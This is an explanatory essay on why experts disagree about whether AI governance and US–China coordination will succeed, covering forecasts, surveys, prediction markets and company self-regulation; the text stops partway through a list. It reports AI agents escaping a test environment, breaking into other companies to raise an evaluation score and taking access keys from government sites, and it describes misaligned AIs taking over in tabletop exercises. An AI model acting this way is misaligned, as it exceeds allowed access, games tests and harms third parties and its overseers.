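# Why experts disagree about whether AI governance and coordination will succeed

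## What is being forecast, and how the question breaks into parts

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that people use to try to control how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of the debate about it concerns the most capable systems, which a few companies, known as frontier developers, train mainly in the United States and China. Some researchers, and the developers themselves, expect these systems to lead within years to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. No company or country wants to fall behind by holding back alone, so much of the problem is coordination, in which two or more companies or states limit what they do on the understanding that the others will too. People who follow the subject closely disagree widely about whether such coordination will happen.

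Two forecasts from the summer of 2026 show how widely experts disagree. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander gave about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed AI pause before the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a scenario in which the two countries strike a verified deal, called Plan A, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends Plan A but does not predict it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the team behind the scenario gives Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance.

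Alexander and Kokotajlo disagree even though both are well informed. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and he largely defers to the group's forecasts of AI progress. Yet his odds on this question are two to eight times the group's. He is the governance optimist of the two, meaning he gives relatively high odds that effective rules or agreements on advanced AI will come in time, and Kokotajlo is the governance pessimist.

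### Four meanings of success

Experts who disagree about whether AI governance will succeed may be forecasting different outcomes. "Success" can mean that rules are adopted, that companies and states obey them, that they arrive in time, or that they reduce harm. A forecaster can reasonably give each outcome a different probability.

Adoption is the easiest part to observe, because a legislature passes a bill or two leaders sign a text, but it is also the least informative. Alexander expects that an agreement with "Pause AI" in its title would probably be a mediocre compromise between factions and could make things worse. His 40% therefore covers only a deal that satisfies both governments and most of the AI safety community. Someone who counts any signed document should give a higher figure, even if they share all his beliefs about politics.

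Governments can also sign an agreement and later drop it. Alexander's examples are New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of the Plan A scenario, reports that the scenario's authors give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. It puts their individual odds of the agreement happening at all at 3–15%, slightly lower than the range in the interview. If the deal has a 10% chance of starting and a 52% chance of then surviving a decade without serious impairment, the chance of both is about 5%.

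A deal can fail because it comes too late, even if everyone obeys it. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs, usually starting a few months before AI research becomes fully automated. In many of them, the players acting as presidents let the AI race continue, then changed their minds after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre. They cooperated to shut everything down, but usually too late. The games' designers already expected a race, and players may not act as real leaders would, so the results are weak evidence of how likely real leaders are to behave this way. They do show that reaching an agreement and reaching it in time are separate events.

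Even timely rules may not make anyone safer. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if Plan A happens. In one exercise, both countries wanted a deal from the start. They restricted the computing power available for AI development but did not open the research to outside inspection, and several years brought little progress on making AI safe. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with people's, took over. Waiting also carries other risks. Alexander, using numbers he admits he invented, estimates that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through bioweapons, 5% through nuclear war and 5% through a general social breakdown.

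Success is a matter of degree. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible responses by how much political will they need and how much time they provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation provides ten years, US government action one to three years, and a leading company using up its own head start two to nine months. Forecasters who disagree about whether nine months is a failure or a partial success may still expect the same events.

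Some disagreements therefore disappear once the parties settle what they mean. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, regards this as a good result and advises people in a dispute to define their terms first. Part of the gap between Alexander and Kokotajlo disappears this way. The word "pause" accounts for little of it, because both forecasts concern a slowdown that the two countries negotiate and monitor. Strictly, a pause is a halt to development above some level, whereas Alexander mostly has in mind pacing, a deliberate slowing that never quite stops. Plan A combines the two. The countries first slow development, then halt it in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and can stay there for as long as the safety problems remain unsolved. The larger difference is in how long each man thinks governments have. Kokotajlo's median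 date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Alexander's most likely scenario puts the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

Suppose, for illustration, that every year brings a 4% chance of a good deal. Over three years that comes to about 12%, which is inside the range Plan A gives. Over twelve years it comes to about 39%, almost exactly Alexander's figure. Two people with identical views of Washington and Beijing could therefore arrive at these two forecasts because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. This example probably overstates the effect of timing. If pressure for a deal grows with the power of AI systems rather than with the number of years that pass, faster progress would produce the same pressure in less time, and timing would explain less of the gap. Still, some of the apparent disagreement about governments is about how fast the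 technology will advance.

### Optimism about governance and optimism about AI

Someone can expect AI governance to fail without being pessimistic about AI. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses to Plan A in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. Someone who agrees with Lee can expect talks between the United States and China to fail without worrying about it, and might even welcome the failure, since the rules would have been costly. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong about AI but accepts that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose anything like Plan A, and say so.

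Nate Soares holds the opposite combination of views. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligence could end in extinction, and he is far more pessimistic than most about the technology. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AIs on safety to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development altogether, an outcome he says "has a shot".

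Someone can give a plan low odds and still think it is worth attempting. Ryan Greenblatt, who ranked the plans by political will, says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile.

Alexander explains why the two kinds of forecast cannot be combined by simple multiplication. Before he considered a pause realistic, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. A 40% chance of a pause would cut that to 12% if a pause removed the danger, but he leaves his estimate at about 20% for two reasons. He argues that pauses are more likely in worlds that were going better anyway, with slower progress and more warnings. He also thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps for a very long time, without removing it.

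### Cruxes and conditional forecasts

If two people agree on what they are forecasting but still disagree about the forecast, they can look for the underlying belief that divides them. A crux is a sub-question whose answer would change a person's view of the main question, and a double crux is a crux for both people. CFAR gives the example of two parents who disagree about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Their disagreement may depend on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge one another by their clothes. If each parent would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about this, it is a double crux, and they can look for evidence on it instead of repeating their conclusions.

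A conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen, puts numbers on the same idea. Say the parents are now forecasting whether uniforms would reduce bullying at their school within a year. Both think the chance is 60% if most of the bullying there is about clothes, and 10% if it is not. They differ only on what the bullying is about: one is 80% sure that it is mostly clothes, the other 20% sure. Each parent's overall forecast is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each case is:

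- (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 50%
- (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 20%

The whole gap of 30 percentage points comes from the parents' disagreement about the bullying, which a survey of the pupils could largely settle. If they had instead agreed about the bullying and disagreed about the 60%, the survey would not have helped.

Political conditions are harder to specify. Alexander gives a 40% chance of a pause at some point, but only a 15% chance that negotiations would end in a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. The second figure is lower, even though American willingness should help, because the two forecasts cover different circumstances. For the 15%, he imagines the present administration changing its mind for no reason, with everything else unchanged. The 40% covers years in which a disaster, growing alarm or a new government might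 change American policy, and a disaster that frightened Washington would probably frighten Beijing too. So a forecaster who answers "what if the United States offered talks?" has to say whether anything prompted the offer.

### The chain of sub-questions

The main forecast is whether effective shared rules on advanced AI will arrive in time. It can be broken into five narrower claims:

1. Frontier developers restrain themselves enough, through limits they set and enforce without legal compulsion (self-regulation), that the situation is still manageable when governments act.
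2. Law keeps up, so that binding rules fit the systems companies are building at the time and not those of several years before.
3. Rival states, above all the United States and China, see more to gain from slowing down together than from racing.
4. Each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement (verification), well enough for the agreement to last.
5. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, pushes governments to act while there is still time.

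Anyone who treats all five as necessary multiplies their probabilities. If each is 80% likely, the product is about 33%. If each is 50% likely, it is about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who differ moderately on each sub-question can differ tenfold on the overall forecast.

There could be a second route to success, also with five links, that works or fails independently of the first. If each route has probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Kokotajlo has come to favour an approach that could develop into a second route, in which the United States regulates its own developers first. This also slows China, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

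| Chance of each link | One route of five links | Two independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 83% |
| 80% | 33% | 55% |
| 50% | 3% | 6% |

In practice the links are correlated, and this can matter more than their individual probabilities. Suppose there is an even chance that political leaders become seriously alarmed about AI, and that each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each link still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 30%, because they tend to hold or fail together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, describes a similar mechanism. It considers binding international coordination "close to impossible" at present, but argues that a crisis would shorten decision times, weaken vetoes and make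 coordination look like the solution. A crisis would then strengthen several links at once.

Correlation between routes, by contrast, reduces how much a second route adds to the chance of success. If both routes depend on the same alarm among leaders, the second raises the total in this example from 30% to about 42%, whereas an independent route would raise it to 50%.

Success may also be possible without every link. Governments might act without a warning shot, for example because of job losses or an election. The fifth link would then not be needed, and the product at 80% per link would rise from 33% to 41%. A forecaster who thinks a strong enough government might stop developers that show no restraint would consider the first link helpful but not necessary.

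Both mistakes are part of the fallacy Yudkowsky describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which is to break an event into many stages, give each a probability, and multiply them to get a misleadingly small number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

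Yudkowsky's main diagnosis is that the probability of each later stage has to assume success at all the earlier ones, and people rarely adjust enough when they only imagine that success. If Trump had won four stages, Silver's original picture of him would have been wrong. Similarly, if the United States and China had already agreed to slow down together, their leaders would have surprised most observers, and would probably put more effort into inspections than today's leaders would. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other paths to the same outcome and shy away from extreme numbers like 95%, so a sceptic can push almost any claim towards zero by listing more steps.

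Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher sympathetic to Plan A, wrote in a comment that thezvi reproduces that he first felt "too many low probability things" had to go right. He then decided he had mistaken the difficulty of the problem for a lack of realism in the plan.

In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objects that calling the practice a fallacy makes it too easy to dismiss a staged estimate without finding any error in it. Another reports that a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled its best forecasters multiplying stages all the time. These readers have a point, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct whenever the probabilities are conditioned correctly and the stages are all necessary. As a safeguard, a forecaster can also estimate the final outcome directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate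 is 30% and five stages multiply to 3%, the estimates are inconsistent, and the forecaster should find out why before trusting either number.

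## What experts forecast in 2026

Alexander and Kokotajlo belong to a small circle of people who worry about superintelligence, so their odds may not be typical. Two surveys in the spring of 2026, one mainly of foreign policy experts and the other of AI experts, reached many more people. Each covered only part of the question of how likely effective shared rules are to arrive in time, and public forecasting sites cover other parts.

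### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organization, ran a survey from 30 April to 16 June that drew 362 responses, which Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. One scale covered how many actors will be able to build frontier AI, from two or three up to dozens. The other covered how coherent international AI governance will be. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defined full coherence as "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", and full fragmentation as each major country running its own competing framework.

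In the published results, where a higher score means more coherence, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents chose a score below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. Only 5% thought that national institutions, such as regulators and courts, would keep pace with AI.

A score of 32 marks a point on a scale between two imagined worlds, not a 32% chance of common rules. Each respondent had to decide what the points in between would look like, so two people who both expect a weak treaty and a patchwork of national laws could score that future 20 and 40. The scale also measures how uniform the rules are, but not how well they work. If the United States and China each passed strict laws without any agreement, governance would count as fragmented, though it might reduce the danger more than a weak common standard would.

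Respondents split into two camps over who will be able to build frontier AI. While 46% expected the ability to stay with a few actors, 54% expected it to spread widely, and only 10% gave a score near the middle, between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suspect that the first camp expects ever larger models to keep performing best, which would keep the frontier expensive, while the second expects breakthroughs that make powerful models small and cheap. A deal between two countries could cover most of the frontier if the first camp is right, but would miss much of it if the second is. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64, so a majority of a younger sample might well have expected it.

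CFR then asked respondents how far each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a serious AI accident. Only 9% expected an accident to make little difference. Opinion was more divided on protests against AI, which 44% expected to make governance more coherent and 35% expected to have minimal effect. Just over half (53%) thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance.

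If respondents took the question literally, the figure for a treaty should be higher, because a binding treaty is close to what the survey meant by coherence. Those who disagreed may have imagined a treaty that major countries would refuse to join, or would sign and then ignore.

Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But the questionnaire asked what an accident would do if one happened, not which trigger was most likely. A respondent could think that an accident would unite governments while doubting that one will happen in the next three years.

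CFR also asked where a binding multilateral framework would come from if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal call "a dim prospect" given relations between the two countries. Three quarters of respondents thought AI would give companies and other non-state actors more leverage over states, and almost 70% expected frontier developers to gain the most. Many worried about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies meant to regulate them.

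The sample limits what we can conclude from the survey. CFR emailed invitations to its own members and to members of an international network of foreign policy institutes, and those who were interested replied. Of the roughly 230 who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 3% were in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is a poor guide to how experts in China see a deal with the United States. While 73% of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations highly, only 39% rated their technical knowledge of AI highly, so they are better judges of whether states will cooperate than of how soon states will need to.

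### The panel of AI experts

The second survey asked for probabilities of defined events, so people can later check the forecasts against what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and some 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Participants explain their reasoning in writing.

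Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the uncertainty that each expert reports. Even if the experts all agreed, a good deal of uncertainty would remain.

In the panel's ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

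Anthropic, a leading American developer, had chosen to withhold its Mythos model from general release, and forecasters disagreed about whether this made an early government restriction on models more likely. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as evidence that models had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also pointed to Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to take effect in August and would let the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily. They added that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom block its publication in advance.

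The two groups may therefore forecast different dates because they disagree about whether company restraint encourages regulation or replaces it. Evidence about what governments do after a company holds a model back should change the dates both groups forecast.

A release restriction is much narrower than effective shared rules. One government's order about one model would count, even if every company kept training stronger systems. The question does not involve China or require any governments to cooperate. An expert could therefore put the chance of a restriction by 2034 at 75% and still expect coordination to fail.

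The panel's dates may be too late. On 12 June, within weeks of the survey's end, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the panel's criterion because the models had already been released. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that by early July the government had lifted the restrictions on one of them and decided to limit access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also notes that both groups on the panel had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

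Whether a first restriction in 2030 would come soon enough depends on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work around 2050, if it does so this century. That would give governments about two decades to build on the restriction. Kokotajlo expects much faster progress, so on his view the restriction would come after the most important moment.

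### Crowd and market forecasts

Forecasting sites publish odds on outcomes closer to the main question, such as a deal between the United States and China. Metaculus pools probabilities entered by volunteers. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies about a 13% chance. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a similar market that uses play money.

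The Swift Centre's panel of expert forecasters estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, will delay AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI). Oscar published the results in December in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks | Before 2030 | 5% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
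| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus, June 2026 |
| Deliberate pacing delays AI that beats top experts by a year or more | None | 19% | Oscar, December 2026 |
| An international moratorium on frontier AGI development, with serious enforcement | Before 2034 | 23% | Manifold, March 2026 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts a model's release on safety grounds | By 2030 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, June 2026 |

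The two Metaculus forecasts have much earlier deadlines than Alexander's 40% forecast, so their lower figures don't necessarily support the Plan A team's low odds. If the chance of an agreement stayed constant from year to year, 9% by the end of 2028 would amount to about 36% over twelve years, close to Alexander's figure. The same calculation gives about 16% for the treaty forecast. The Metaculus forecasts are therefore compatible with either view, depending on how strict the agreement has to be and how long governments have. Neither Metaculus question requires a deal good enough to satisfy Alexander, and adding that requirement would lower the odds.

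The Manifold figure deserves little weight because the market has so few traders that one enthusiast can move the price. An enforced moratorium should also be harder to get than a simple agreement, though the market's deadline is later. An older Metaculus forecast better shows the effect of a looser definition. In August 2025, 22 people answering a question in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance that the United States and China would be party to any treaty that controls AI development, or only monitors it, at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

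The Swift Centre's 19% is higher than the odds of a US–China deal partly because a US law or a decision by the companies could cause the delay without a treaty. Oscar estimates that adding the panel's forecasts to the AI Futures Project's timelines, which assume no pacing, would delay the median date for such AI by seven to nine months. Oscar assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The result would change if fast progress frightened governments into acting or left them no time to act.

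Forecasts about a single company can change quickly. On 10 October, traders on Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that people had considered this possibility fringe only months before. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next models until January, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic delays training of next AI models until January*.

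Forecasters also thought a US federal law unlikely in 2026, though their questions differed. In July, 820 people answering Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave it 21%. Traders on Manifold's question of the same name, which uses the same criteria, had given it 26% in May. Both questions would resolve yes if either Congress or the president imposed one new safety requirement on a private company, such as reporting incidents. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket traders gave 13% at the end of May on a question that required Congress to pass a bill.

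Kalshi's traders put the chance that AI regulation would become law in 2026 at 32% in March and 17% in early June (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*; ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). Kalshi's rules would count a law that stopped Americans from using foreign language models. Congress might pass such a law to compete with China, and the law would not help the two countries coordinate. Only about $7,000 was traded in total, so the price reflects the opinions of very few people. All four forecasts stop at the end of 2026, so someone who expected Congress to act in 2028 could have agreed with all of them.

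In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government will control an American AI company or project before 2029, more than twice the odds they gave a US–China agreement on AI limits by the same date. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 72 forecasters gave a 10% chance in August 2025 that the government would have formal power to veto the deployment of frontier models before 2028. State control could make a later deal easier, since a government can more readily promise to slow down a project that it runs, but it could also turn the race into a contest between two governments.

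Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting sites cover only a small sample of questions and that their resolution criteria are easy to game. He reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The governance debate most lacks conditional forecasts. The sites give odds for a treaty, but not for a treaty after a serious accident or a change of president.

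### The main positions

The groups broadly agree that governance lags behind the technology and will probably continue to on its present course. They disagree more about what could change that. Most of CFR's respondents think an accident would help, but LEAP's median forecasts imply only about a 30% chance by 2035 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Someone who accepted both views would expect governance to remain fragmented in 2035 and would still see an accident as its best chance of improving.

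People who write about a deal between the United States and China disagree about what to ask for as well as what to expect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a narrower deal. As summarized in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, it would ban some dangerous uses, require tests before release and set a speed limit on the use of AI to automate AI development. Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips and other measures to slow China down.

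Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that talks on AI risk should be treated as a dialogue on reducing risks rather than an arms control negotiation. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, published in September 2026 as the two presidents prepared to meet, advises against either counting on a slowdown or ruling one out.

| Position | Who holds it |
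|---|---|
| The US and China should lead a halt until AI can advance safely | Scher and colleagues |
| A well-designed US–China pause has a substantial chance, about 40% | Scott Alexander |
| A verified slowdown is worth pursuing but unlikely | Daniel Kokotajlo's group (5–20%); Ryan Greenblatt |
| The US should seek a limited deal with China while slowing Chinese development | Dario Amodei |
| Talks should reduce particular risks and not aim for arms-control-style limits | Brookings |
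| Rules will still be fragmented in 2035, though an accident could bring them together | Most respondents in Brandt and Segal |
| A Western government is as likely as not to restrict a model's release by 2030 | The median expert on the LEAP panel |
| Superintelligence is not close, so there is nothing to slow down | Timothy B. Lee |

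## Whether AI companies will restrain themselves

Companies can act sooner than any legislature, so the first question is whether they will regulate themselves. Self-regulation only has to keep the situation manageable until governments act, so a forecaster who expects governments to act within a year can expect success with less restraint from companies than one who expects government action to take ten years.

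### How self-regulation is meant to work

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out what the company will do if its models become dangerous. The company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or doing AI research without human help, and tests new models for them. It promises that if a model crosses a stated threshold, it will add safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft, and will withhold the model or stop training if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in 2023, and other leading developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write their own.

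The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the framework. Experts therefore disagree about what would make a company keep such a promise once doing so became expensive.

Optimists see several reasons why AI companies might restrain themselves. Customers and governments may prefer a developer with a reputation for care, which would make companies compete on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to create one. Courts can make a developer pay for harm its models cause. Skilled researchers are scarce, and they can resign or speak out. Few companies work at the frontier, so their leaders could in principle agree on terms among themselves.

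Pessimists reply that the financial incentives against restraint are much stronger. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not, and its managers know this when they decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

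Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. The invented numbers below show how much one company gains in each case.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, racing is worth one point more than slowing down, so both companies race and get 1 when they could have had 3. But suppose the company believes that racing could cause a disaster that would ruin it too, so that racing while the rival slows down is worth only 2. Its best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above 50%.

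In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing even if it is sure its rivals will slow down, so only a penalty from outside will stop the race. In the altered game, each company would rather slow down if its rivals do, so reassurance about them is enough. Much of the disagreement about self-regulation is about which game the companies are playing. Their leaders' statements cannot settle it, because a company in either game would want its rivals to think it was ready to slow down.

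### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided these into 30 indicators, each worded as in the original text. One indicator is whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They gave a company one point on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and none otherwise.

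The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

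These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security barely develop models. Apple had been a signatory for only five months when the search ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they mainly criticise the commitments themselves, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them. The study also could not show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

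A higher average would not have reassured a pessimist much either, because none of the 30 indicators concerns delaying a model or stopping its training. The commitments mostly covered testing, reporting and research, which require little of a large company, and the leading developers did most of what they had promised. The study therefore supports modest optimism that frontier developers keep undemanding public commitments, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up a lead.

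### When restraint was expensive

Evidence on whether AI companies will restrain themselves when doing so is expensive comes from a few cases, nearly all of them in 2026. The main earlier test came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, as Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) recounts. Amodei, however, says he rejected the idea at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so safety researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer.

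In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos, which it said had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Keeping its most capable model off the market meant giving up sales, so optimists can fairly count this as restraint. ProMarket reports that some critics regard the security measures around Mythos as a marketing gimmick and a pretext for not sharing the model more widely. The decision could have been both restraint and marketing, since the announcement also advertised how capable Anthropic's models had become. A more serious limitation of this restraint is that a company can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

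Two months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Pessimists see this as the clearest case of a company rewriting a rule as the rule became more likely to constrain it. In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

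In a June essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause would change which developer was in front without creating any wider process for deciding what to do. If the least careful developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. This is a reasonable argument for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but Felstead points out that every developer may believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

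OpenAI has stopped training twice. It first stopped in July, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. It stopped again in late September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. In one case, the agents had found access keys for data at the Department of Education. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

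Nobody in government had ordered either halt. In the week of the second, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The halts therefore disproved some pessimists' prediction that no leading company would stop training while its rivals continued, and Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining its next models until January is further evidence against it. Still, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had caused trouble outside the company, whereas a safety framework is supposed to catch the danger beforehand. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to start again. These cases are evidence that companies will stop briefly after a scare, but much weaker evidence that a company would stay stopped for a year while a competitor overtook it.

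### The calls for pacing

In the summer of 2026, the companies and their staff moved from acting alone to asking for a joint slowdown. In its June essay, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day.

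The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Some went further in their own comments. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, for example, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

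Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped to shape the letter's wording, so the letter was more than staff putting pressure on their employers. OpenAI also said in its own statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Six weeks later, in an essay published on 12 September, Amodei argued that this point had come. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down by even a year or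 two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

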